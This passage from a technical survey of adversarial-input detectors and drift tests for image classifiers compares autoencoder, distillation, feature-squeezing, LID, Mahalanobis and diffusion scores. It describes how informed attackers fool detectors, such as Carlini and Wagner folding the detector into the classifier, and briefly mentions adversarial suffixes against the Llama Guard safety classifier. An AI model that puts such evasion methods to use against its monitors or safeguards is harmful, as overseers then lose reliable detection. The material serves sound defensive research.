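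In Seldon's code, the sorting also excludes from both groups the photographs that ResNet-56 got wrong before any corruption, about 7% of the test set. An operator's reference set would contain such photographs, and because they are among the normal inputs most likely to score high, harmed images would stand out less. The experiment therefore shows that the score is associated with wrong predictions, but it doesn't establish how reliably a batch test would detect a fall in accuracy.

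The average score of the harmed images fell slightly as the corruption became more severe, which seems backwards at first. Vacanti and Van Looveren attribute this to the larger changes in the images, which reduce the difference between the classifier's predictions for the input and its reconstruction. Mild noise may flip a prediction while leaving most of the picture intact, so the autoencoder can still produce a reconstruction that the classifier labels correctly. Heavy noise removes information that the autoencoder can't restore, so the classifier is more likely to give the reconstruction the same wrong label as the input.

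In the earlier two-class example, an input with the prediction (0.20, 0.80) scored 1.05 because the prediction for its reconstruction was (0.85, 0.15). If heavy corruption changed the reconstruction's prediction to (0.35, 0.65), the score would be only 0.05, although the classifier's answer would be just as wrong. A high score therefore depends on the autoencoder recovering something of the original image, so the size of an individual score is a poor guide to how badly an image has been damaged. A batch test need not get weaker as corruption gets worse, however, because severe corruption also harms more images.

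### Later tests

One outside group (Wintel, Christ and Brenner, 2020) has published a partial test in *Countermeasure with Autoencoder Detection*, a tutorial hosted by a Stuttgart university. They trained the autoencoder on STL-10, a collection of larger colour photographs in ten classes. Their classifier correctly labelled 78.7% of normal test photographs and 7.8% of attacked ones. When given the autoencoder's reconstructions instead, it correctly labelled 55.7% of the normal photographs and 55.0% of the attacked ones.

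Wintel and colleagues take the nearly equal figures as a sign that the autoencoder removes the attack. That is a fair reading, but the autoencoder also lowered the classifier's accuracy on normal photographs by 23 percentage points. The reconstruction therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one for at least 23% of them. Such disagreements raise the scores of normal inputs and make attacks harder to pick out. In the tutorial, they tested only the correction and did not calculate an AUC or run a drift test. They expected further tuning to improve the results.

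Searches of preprints and the open web found no independent tests, from 2026 or earlier, of this detector's score or its drift alarm. The published evidence for both comes from the people who built them.

Work on a related score suggests how results might change with other attacks and data. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) calculated the same divergence on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary autoencoder that copied images very accurately. Most Carlini-Wagner images had higher divergences than normal images. Images altered by projected gradient descent, a multi-step relative of the fast gradient sign method, did not, even though their changes were about 24 times as large. The likely reason is that the copies lost the tiny Carlini-Wagner changes but kept the larger ones. This result fits the argument against faithful copies and means that success against Carlini-Wagner doesn't guarantee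 success against a cruder attack. Liu and colleagues had to add pixel error as a second measure to catch both attacks.

Comparing predictions worked less well on sensor readings. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025), Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues rounded or smoothed the readings instead of using an autoencoder. They flagged any input whose predictions before and after this change had a KL divergence above 0.1. They measured results by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Across seven ways of simplifying the data and six models, F1 ranged from 0.08 to 0.52 on records from car-charging stations and from 0 to 0.79 on readings from a simulated clean room. Results depended heavily on the simplification and model, so good results on photographs may not carry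 over to tabular data.

The 2020 paper did not test informed attacks, in which the attacker tries to fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low at the same time. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested four detectors against such attacks, but the autoencoder score was not one of them. All four failed on two of the four image datasets, and only Rojas's own detector withstood the attacks on the other two.

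## What do ordinary drift tests miss, and what do they flag needlessly?

The autoencoder score needs a second neural network, and few people have tested it. An ordinary drift test is simpler. It checks whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set, whatever caused a change. Adversarial scores are worth the extra work only if they detect attacks that ordinary tests miss or avoid needless alarms that ordinary tests raise.

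### How an ordinary test works

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and two-sample tests tend to lose power when each item contains so many. Most drift tests for images therefore begin by reducing each input to a shorter list. Rabanser and colleagues compared the main options:

- Raw features, which for an image are the pixel values themselves, with no reduction at all.
- Projections, which are weighted sums of the pixels. Principal components analysis chooses the weights that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible, while a random projection draws them by chance.
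- An encoder, the compressing half of an autoencoder. Rabanser and colleagues used it to produce 32 numbers per image, and also tried one with random weights and no training.
- The deployed classifier's class probabilities.

The software then compares these numbers with the same numbers for the reference set. If it runs k separate KS tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by k. For samples of n and m inputs, the gap that each test needs for an alarm is then about

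√(½ × ln(2k / 0.05)) × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

With 1,000 inputs in each sample, this is 0.061 for a single adversarial score, 0.077 for ten class probabilities and 0.108 for 3,072 pixels. The correction is stricter than necessary when the numbers rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels do. Alibi Detect also offers a less strict correction that allows a chosen proportion of false positives.

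The alternative is to test all the numbers together with MMD. The version in *Failing Loudly* measures the similarity of two inputs x and y as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and σ is the median distance in the two samples combined. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the batch, minus twice the average between the two. If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.2. The p-value is the share of random divisions of the pooled samples that give a result at least as large.

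Testing variables together can reveal changes that separate tests miss. Suppose two features used to rise together, and now one rises when the other falls. Each feature may still take the same values as often as before, so separate KS tests would find nothing. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness on 20 artificial data streams with concept drift but no change in the distribution of the inputs. With the label included among the tested variables, separate KS tests missed the drift in two of the five families of streams, while MMD detected it in all five. MMD also needed the label or some substitute to detect the drift, because the distribution of the inputs had not changed.

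### Two different questions

A test on adversarial scores uses the same statistics as an ordinary drift test but measures a different quantity. The table compares the two tests, using the autoencoder score as an example.

| | Ordinary drift test | Test on adversarial scores |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Have the inputs or predictions changed? | Do predictions for inputs and their reconstructions disagree more than usual? |
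| Measurement | Pixels, projections, encoder outputs or class probabilities | One divergence per input |
| Typical triggers | New class proportions, lighting or noise, and attacks that change the measured numbers | Attacks or corruption that the autoencoder partly undoes |
| Misses | Changes that leave the distribution of the measured numbers as it was | Attacks that fool the classifier on both the input and its reconstruction, and some heavy corruption |

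Neither test can detect concept drift from the inputs alone if the inputs keep the same distribution.

Alibi Detect's *Model Distillation drift detector on CIFAR-10* shows this difference in what triggers an alarm, using a related score that replaces the autoencoder with a smaller classifier trained to imitate the original. Seldon's developers mixed corrupted photographs into batches of 100 and ran KS tests on the scores. The tests gave a clear signal once 20% to 30% of a batch consisted of photographs that the classifier misclassified because of the corruption. Corrupted photographs that it still classified correctly caused no alarm on average, even when they made up most of the batch. An operator would see a less clean separation, because a real camera fault would produce both kinds of photograph at once.

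### Attacks in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues first posted *Failing Loudly* in 2018, and researchers still use its experiments as a benchmark. They trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made ten kinds of change to the test images, including random noise, rotation and zooming, the removal of images from one class, and adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. For most kinds, they changed a tenth, half or all of the relevant images and repeated each trial on five random splits of the data. Each figure for adversarial examples therefore comes from 30 trials (two datasets, three proportions and five splits).

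The best method overall, and the most convenient, was to run KS tests on the class probabilities that the classifier already produces. With 1,000 images, it detected 70% of changes, compared with 54% for KS tests on raw pixels. Its detection rate for adversarial examples was higher, at 83%. This makes sense because an attacker alters an image to change the classifier's output.

With the classifier's output, however, MMD detected only 50% of the changes at the same batch size, fewer than with any other reduction. MMD did best with the untrained encoder, detecting 61% of all changes but only 40% of the adversarial ones. The encoder's random weights are unrelated to the classifier's decision boundaries, so an attack fitted to those boundaries may hardly affect the encoder's output.

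Another popular method trains a new classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. If the classifier succeeds more often than chance on inputs it has not trained on, the two samples differ. Rabanser and colleagues found that this method detected only 21% of changes with 100 images and 51% with 1,000. Training uses half the data, which leaves less for the test. The method is usually called "adversarial validation", but it has nothing to do with attacks.

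These results are limited because the experiments did not include attacks subtler than the fast gradient sign method, such as Carlini-Wagner, and because a high proportion of the images, at least one in ten, were altered. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that outlier detection, which examines inputs one at a time, might work better when only 10% of the images in a batch are unusual. An adversarial score fits this suggestion because it measures each input before the batch test combines the results.

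Rabanser and colleagues also wrote that their approach was "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". Any reduction gives many different inputs the same short list of numbers, so an attacker who knows the reduction can look for harmful inputs whose numbers match those of normal ones. Rabanser and colleagues thought such a match was very unlikely without an attacker.

An invented example shows how this could defeat a test on class probabilities. A batch of 1,000 digits contains 100 fours and 100 nines. The attacker alters 50 of the fours so that the classifier labels them as nines, and 50 of the nines so that it labels them as fours, each with the usual confidence. The classifier still outputs 100 fours and 100 nines. Its accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points, but its probabilities have the same distribution as before, so a test on them cannot detect the attack,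 however large the batch.

The autoencoder score could detect this attack if the reconstructions recovered the right digits. Suppose 80% of the altered digits score above a value that only 5% of normal digits exceed. The altered digits make up a tenth of the batch, so the expected gap is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.075, which is above the 0.061 needed for detection with 1,000 inputs in each sample. The score works mainly against attackers who don't know about the autoencoder.

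Tests that don't use classifier output can also miss drift. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) showed that some kinds of drift escape many commonly used detectors.

### The 2026 replication

Pullu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, repeated some of the experiments in *Failing Loudly* before testing drift detectors on company data. Averaged over batch sizes, their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points, depending on the method, so they seem to have rebuilt the tests correctly.

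Their breakdown by dataset shows a weakness that wasn't visible in the original paper's pooled figures. The table shows how often each test detected two kinds of change in batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Test | Adversarial examples | Changes to both images and class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel | 0% | about 60% |
| KS on random projections | 0% | about 60% |
| MMD | 7% | about 60% |

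The adversarial figures rest on 15 comparisons each, so 7% means a single detection. A test that detected an attack one time in five would have about a 3.5% chance of finding none in 15 independent attempts, so the results rule out a good detection rate but not a low one. The figures for combined changes rest on 30 comparisons because they cover two versions of the change.

Larger batches did not help KS tests on pixels. When Pullu and colleagues pooled both datasets, the tests' median p-value stayed above 0.05 at every batch size up to 10,000, even when every image was adversarial. MMD had a median of about 0.02 for fully adversarial batches of 500 to 1,000 images, but when only 10% of the images were adversarial, no test reached significance at any batch size.

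Pullu and colleagues explain that adversarial changes target the decision boundary and barely change the distribution of each pixel. For example, if a pixel's brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an attacker raises it by 0.03 in every image, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is only 0.03. With 1,000 images in each sample, the corrected test detects a change only when that gap reaches 0.108. In practice, the attacker brightens the pixel in some images and darkens it in others, so the changes partly cancel out and the gap is even smaller.

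Some ordinary tests can detect attacks. The replication covered tests on pixels and random projections, but not on the classifier's output, which had worked best in 2018. The original 83% corresponds to 25 detections in 30 trials. At most 15 of these came from MNIST, so at least 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 trials must have raised an alarm. If the attacks in the two studies were similarly strong, the choice of what to measure explains why the 2018 study detected attacks in at least 10 of 15 trials and the replication in none.

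*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also found that ordinary monitoring can detect attacks. It describes a monitor for models that screen text for harmful content. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams with changed traffic. In 694 of them, the alarm came after the change had begun, and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. One kind of change was adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a request to fool the model. The average delay before an alarm was 27.9 steps for Llama Guard, a safety classifier built on a language model, and 36.5 steps for DeBERTa, a smaller text model. Suffixes were the easiest change to detect for Llama Guard but the hardest for DeBERTa, so how easily a monitor detects an attack can depend on the model being attacked.

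### Alarms without harm

Some needless alarms occur when nothing has changed at all. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing every day's batch from the reference data. Any alarm was therefore false. The worst method was the population stability index (PSI), a common choice in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins, usually ten, and adds up

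(p − q) × ln(p / q)

over the bins, where p and q are the shares of the two samples in each bin. Singh used the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100 and on 1.6 days on average with 200.

PSI's fixed threshold of 0.2 causes false alarms because it doesn't adjust for batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. With 14 features, at least one is likely to exceed 0.2 on most days. KS tests adjust for batch size and raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's counts for KS and MMD are identical with and without it.

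A correctly calibrated test can still flag a real but harmless change. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, whose official training and test images should come from the same distribution. Their tests detected a difference, and many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. The classifier handled both well. In another experiment, they split an existing collection of object photographs by camera angle, putting views from one half of each turn in the reference set and views from the other half in the batch. The tests correctly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

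*When to Trust a PFN*, which Rabanser co-wrote, measured how common such alarms are on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 cases. In seven of the datasets, the change was harmless by the paper's cut-off of about 4.8 percentage points. The tests' thresholds were meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate on unchanged data. A test on class probabilities raised an alarm for 53% of the batches with harmless changes, averaged over the seven datasets, and for 88% of those with harmful ones. For a version of MMD, the figures were 83% and 94%. It reacted to almost any change, so its alarms gave the operator little information about harm.

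In the most striking case, a set of income records, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the change, yet both tests raised an alarm every time. The alarms were correct that the data had changed, but an operator who took them as warnings of failure would have investigated a model that was performing better than before.

*When to Trust a PFN* gives a mathematical reason for this. Accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a test of the whole input distribution also reacts when cases move around outside that region. The paper's own detector reduces the problem but still raised an alarm for nearly every batch in two of the harmless datasets. The paper did not test adversarial scores and excludes adversarial inputs from its scope.

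A small p-value doesn't mean that a change is harmful either, so ranking alarms by p-value can put the less serious problem first. In Alibi Detect's CIFAR-10 demonstration, a random encoder reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, each checked with a KS test. Increased brightness lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92.8% to 89.1%, but all 32 tests detected it, most with p-values so small that the software printed zero. Pixelation lowered accuracy to 36.7%, but only one of the 32 tests detected it.

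### A change in class proportions

In the same Alibi Detect demonstration, an adversarial score avoids a needless alarm. Seldon's developers split the 10,000 test photographs into two equal halves, a reference set and a batch, without altering any of them. Each of the first five classes made up 15% of the reference set and 5% of the batch, and the other five classes had the reverse proportions.

KS tests on the ten class probabilities all detected drift, and the largest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such tests should detect this change, because if trucks become three times as common, high probabilities for "truck" become about three times as common too. But the classifier was still right 92.8% of the time, the same as on the full test set, and the KS test on adversarial scores did not flag this batch.

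Each score compares the classifier's predictions for a photograph before and after reconstruction. These are nearly the same for any truck or frog that the classifier recognises, so replacing frogs with trucks changes the distribution of scores only if the two classes have different scores. With 5,000 photographs in each sample, a gap of about 0.027 between the samples' score distributions would have been enough for an alarm, so the new proportions can't have changed the distribution much.

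The comparison was not quite fair, because the two tests used different reference sets. For the adversarial scores, the code draws a new reference set at random from all the test photographs, so its classes are roughly balanced. Each class's share then went from about 10% to 5% or 15%, a smaller change than in the ordinary test. About half of the batch's photographs were also in the new reference set, which reduces chance differences between the samples and makes a false alarm less likely. The ordinary test would very probably have detected the smaller change too, so neither difference fully explains the result, but a proper comparison would use the same photographs for both tests.

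The demonstration also covers only one change in class proportions, a fairly convenient one because the classifier was about equally accurate before and after. If a batch consisted mostly of classes that the classifier often confuses, accuracy would fall and the scores would probably rise. The alarm would then correctly warn of harmful drift, even though nobody had attacked the model.

Adversarial scores didn't prevent every needless alarm even in this demonstration. The test on these scores also reported drift for the brighter photographs, which had lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than four percentage points. Those batches contained 10,000 photographs, so a gap of about 0.024 was enough to trigger an alarm. An operator willing to accept a ten-point drop would not have needed that alarm.

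## Which other scores can be computed for a single input?

A drift test on adversarial scores needs only one number per input, which doesn't have to come from an autoencoder. The KS detector in Seldon's *Alibi Detect* accepts any function that turns inputs into numbers. The KS test depends only on the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. An operator can therefore use a different score without changing the rest of the procedure.

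### A smaller copy of the model

One candidate is Alibi Detect's distillation score, which replaces the autoencoder with a smaller copy of the classifier. If M(x) is the deployed classifier's prediction and D(x) is the copy's, the score is

KL(M(x) || D(x)).

The copy learns from normal inputs, so it mostly agrees with the classifier on them. Its decision boundaries differ slightly from the classifier's, so it may still classify an attacked input correctly, in which case the divergence is large.

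Training the copy requires the classifier's predictions but not its internals, so this score, unlike the autoencoder's, would also work for a rented model.

The main weakness of the distillation score is that attacks often carry over from one model to another. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that this happens even between models trained on completely different data. A copy trained to imitate the classifier probably shares more of its mistakes than an independent model would, and if both make the same mistake, the score stays low. Models trained on different features of the data might share fewer mistakes. Seldon's batch test of the score used corrupted photographs, so it doesn't show how often attacks carry over to the copy.

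### Simplifying the input

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses fixed image filters in place of Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder. One filter reduces the number of shades. To keep i bits per pixel, it multiplies each brightness between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. If an attacker changes each pixel of a handwritten digit by at most 0.3, any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8 still rounds to the same colour, so most of the attack disappears. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated altered pixels. Non-local means averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

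The score is the total difference between the predictions before and after filtering:

Σ |M(x)ᵢ − M(x′)ᵢ|,

where x′ is the filtered image. It ranges from 0 to 2. In the earlier two-class example, the attacked input whose prediction changed from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.85, 0.15) would score 1.30, and the normal input in the top row would score 0.04. When the operator uses several filters, the highest score counts, because nobody knows in advance which filter will suit the attack.

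The combined filters reached an AUC of 0.994 on MNIST, 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.942 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, with about 5% false flags, the filters caught nearly all successful Carlini-Wagner examples but only 21% of those made with the fast gradient sign method. These rates are based on about 50 images per attack. The filters probably missed more of the fast gradient sign examples because that method makes larger changes, which the filters don't fully remove. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used an autoencoder that copied images accurately.

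This difference would matter for a batch test. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the KS test needs a gap of about 0.061. By the rule f × (d − a), producing that gap at the detector's threshold would take a batch with about 6% Carlini-Wagner examples, or about 38% fast gradient sign method examples unless another score value separated the latter better from clean inputs.

*Feature Squeezing* also directly compares its filters with MagNet's autoencoders, with the thresholds set to give equal shares of false flags. On MNIST, MagNet caught 92% of the attacked images and the filters caught 69%. On CIFAR-10, the filters caught 61% and MagNet caught 50%. However, MagNet's autoencoders are trained to copy pixels, so the comparison doesn't show how the filters would compare with an autoencoder trained to match predictions.

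### Distance from normal data

Other scores use the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers, called features, and measure how unusual they are. The Mahalanobis distance does this relative to the average features of normal inputs. For an input with features z, it is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 10. A deviation of 1 then counts as a distance of 10 in the steadier feature but only 0.1 in the more variable one. Normal inputs tend to cluster by class, so detectors usually take the distance to the nearest class average. An attack has to alter the features that determine the predicted class, and this can produce combinations that are rare in normal data.

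Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead look at how an input's neighbours are spread around it. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, but doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. In a region with many dimensions, therefore, most of the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest of them. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

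LID(x) = −1 / ((1/k) × Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)).

Invented distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. Distances of 3.2, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 9.8.

Ma and colleagues argue that normal images lie near a surface with few dimensions because they vary in relatively few ways. An attacker can change every pixel separately, which moves the image slightly off that surface. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions. In one of their illustrations, a normal and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, but the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

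The software calculates LID at several layers, and a small classifier combines the results into one score. The classifier must be trained on adversarial examples, so the operator must choose in advance which attacks to prepare for. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples made on a different network. This is a serious gap because attackers without access to the real model often use this method.

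*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports ImageNet tests of detectors trained on attacks against ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. On projected gradient descent attacks against the same network, the AUC was 0.975 for LID and 0.977 for the Mahalanobis distance. On attacks made for the 101-layer version, the AUCs fell to 0.763 and 0.770, respectively. Some of those images may not have fooled the 50-layer network, which could explain part of the fall.

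### Diffusion models and random noise

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, EPS-AD, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. At each noise level t, the diffusion model estimates the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), which is the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable. Papers on diffusion models call this gradient the "score", but it is a list of numbers as long as the image. EPS-AD turns it into an adversarial score as follows:

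1. The software adds random noise to the input at a series of levels, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
2. The diffusion model estimates the gradient at each level, and the software averages the gradients.
3. The software calculates the MMD between this average and the corresponding averages for a set of normal images.

When MMD is computed for a single input, one of its two samples contains only that input, so the result depends mainly on how closely the input's average gradient resembles those of normal inputs.

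Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why attacked inputs should score high. If normal images followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their average gradients would centre on zero, and an attack would shift that centre in proportion to δ. Real photographs don't follow such a distribution, so the proof only motivates the method.

In experiments, EPS-AD detected attacks much better than the older scores did. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, its AUC rounded to 1.0000 for all twelve attacks. With changes of 1/255, its AUC ranged from 0.955 to 0.9997, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for the Mahalanobis distance. Attacks made on another network were no harder to detect, because EPS-AD doesn't use the classifier. For the same reason, it can't distinguish changes that affect the prediction from changes that don't, so a new camera with unfamiliar but harmless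 noise might raise the score too. EPS-AD also needs some adversarial examples to train its similarity measure. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 from each of two versions of the fast gradient sign method.

A simpler use of randomness is dropout, which switches off random parts of the classifier each time it runs. The score is the variance of the resulting predictions:

U(x) = (1/L) × Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) × Σ F_r(x)‖²,

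where F_r(x) is the prediction in run r and L is the number of runs. An adversarial example often lies near a decision boundary, where small disturbances can change the answer. When Carlini and Wagner tested this score with 30 runs, it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, as long as the attacker ignored the detector.

### Cost and use on batches

The times in the table are Zhang and colleagues' measurements on one graphics card. The last column covers only the studies discussed here.

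| Score | Preparation | Work per input | Tested on batches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled copy | Train a smaller model | One pass through the smaller model | Yes, with corrupted photographs |
| Feature squeezing | Choose filters and a threshold | One classifier pass per filter | No |
| LID | Train on normal, noisy and attacked inputs | 0.012 s on CIFAR-10, 0.020 s on ImageNet | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Estimate averages and covariances, train on attacked inputs | 0.029 s on CIFAR-10, 0.069 s on ImageNet | No |
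| EPS-AD | Obtain a diffusion model, train the similarity measure | 0.043 s on CIFAR-10, 2.369 s on ImageNet | No |
| Dropout | Choose a threshold | About 30 classifier passes | Only a related measure |

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whole batches partly with a related measure, which is how the classifier's features vary when random noise is added to the inputs.

EPS-AD takes 2.369 seconds to score an ImageNet photograph, so scoring a million would take one graphics card 27 days. That is too slow for checking every input to a busy service, but a batch test can use a sample. Scoring 1,000 photographs would take about 40 minutes.

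### Ten detectors defeated in 2017

An attacker can target any of these scores as well as the classifier. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, six of the ten did significantly worse than their authors had believed. When the attacker knew about the detector, five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

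Carlini and Wagner's basic method was to treat the detector as part of the classifier. They added an "attack" class to the classifier's N classes and set it to have the highest score whenever the detector would flag the input. They then ran the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined model, with an ordinary wrong class as the target. An image that the combined model assigns to the target class has fooled both the classifier and the detector. One of the ten detectors was a neural network that caught 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it. The attack on the combined model fooled it every time, and the average change to the image, measured as distance in pixel space, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

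The same method failed at first against dropout, which still caught 60% of the attacks and so seemed to resist informed attackers. Carlini and Wagner then looked for a single change that would fool many random versions of the network, and 98% of the new attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but they were still invisible.

Keeping the defence's exact settings secret helped little. Attackers who knew the type of defence could train their own version and make adversarial examples against it. On MNIST, 90% of these examples also fooled the real dropout defence.

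Most of the scores described above were not among the ten, so they might do better. *Feature Squeezing* reports a test on MNIST where informed attackers succeeded 68% of the time when they could change pixels by any amount, but at most 1% of the time when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Choosing the cut-off between black and white at random lowered the 68% to 17%, but attackers who prepared for three different cut-offs raised it to 46.5%. These results come only from MNIST, which Carlini and Wagner had warned against relying on. In their tests, the detector that did best on MNIST, which estimated how densely normal inputs surround a given input, was useless on CIFAR-10.

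Zhang and colleagues tested EPS-AD on CIFAR-10 with attacks designed both to fool the classifier and to keep the EPS-AD score low. As they gave more weight to the low score, the share of attacks that fooled the classifier fell from 96% to 4%, while the AUC stayed above 0.91. They take this as evidence of robustness, but at the heaviest weighting, nearly all the attacked images used to compute the AUC had failed to fool the classifier. Their standard setting for such attacks also allowed only five steps, and a longer search might have found images that met both goals. Zhou and colleagues describe detection with diffusion models as vulnerable to informed attacks that also use diffusion models.

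### Is detection easier than classification?

Researchers turned to detection partly because noticing that an image had been altered seemed easier than classifying it correctly despite the alteration. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty is small if computing time is unlimited.

Suppose a detector accepts a normal image and classifies it correctly. Suppose also that it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that withstands any change up to ε/2:

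1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, return the predicted class.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the class of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must classify it correctly.

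Nobody can run this classifier in practice, because searching all the nearby images would take far too long. Its use is as a check on published claims. If a detector really works at distance ε, its accuracy shouldn't be far above that of the best robust classifiers at ε/2. Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. Three of those 12 use scores described above:

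| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr thinks it more likely that the detectors were weaker than they seemed than that the researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. EPS-AD may also be weaker than it seems. If its AUC of 1.0000 on ImageNet held for every possible attack up to 4/255, it would imply a classifier that loses almost no accuracy to changes of 2/255. The ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 55% accuracy at 1/255.

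The argument assumes that unlimited computing time at prediction would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr cites evidence that classifiers lack training data rather than computing power, but has no proof. The argument also assumes that a detector's published results are meant to cover all attacks. If they are meant to cover only attackers who don't know about the detector, there is no contradiction.

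Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Detection's advantage is therefore only a factor of two in the size of the change. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255.

The theorem applies to detectors that accept or reject individual inputs, so it doesn't directly limit a batch test. But if an attacker can give every altered input an ordinary score, the batch will look ordinary too.

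### Tests against informed attackers since then

Carlini and Wagner asked researchers proposing new detectors to use strong attacks, show that informed attackers fail, and test on more than MNIST. They also asked them to report detection rates at a stated false-alarm rate, preferably 1%, and to release their code, which had not been released for seven of the ten detectors.

Recent papers more often include attackers who know about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which is about transferring detectors between networks, includes attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), whose detector looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, includes attackers with full knowledge of both the network and the detector. But calling an attack "adaptive" doesn't always mean that it takes the detector into account. Zhang and colleagues use the word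 for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that target only the classifier.

The most recent comparison, *Learning to Verify* (2026), covers CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Each detector faced an attack aimed at its own score and used a threshold that rejected 5% of normal inputs. The paper's own detector, which was trained on informed attacks, did best on all three datasets. But in one test with projected gradient descent, 53.8% of the attacks got past it, and its AUC was 0.817. Without that training, 99.8% got past it, and its AUC was 0.0098.

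An AUC that close to zero means the attacked inputs almost always scored as more normal than the normal ones. This kind of overshoot calls for a two-sided KS test, although an attacker who expected the test could aim for typical scores rather than the lowest possible ones. The trained detector might also be more useful on batches than on single inputs. If the 46% of attacks it stopped all scored above the threshold, the rule f × (d − a) gives an alarm once about 15% of the inputs in a 1,000-input batch are attacked.

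## Does testing a batch of inputs as a whole catch more attacks?

A KS test on adversarial scores compares one number per input, so it detects only changes that affect that number. Another kind of test describes each input by many numbers, such as its pixels or its features in one of the classifier's hidden layers, and compares the whole batch with the reference set directly. Such a test can use patterns that exist only in a group. For example, attacked images might resemble one another less than normal images do.

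### MMD and the permutation test

Most tests of this kind use MMD. For n reference inputs x₁, …, xₙ and m batch inputs y₁, …, yₘ, the usual estimate is

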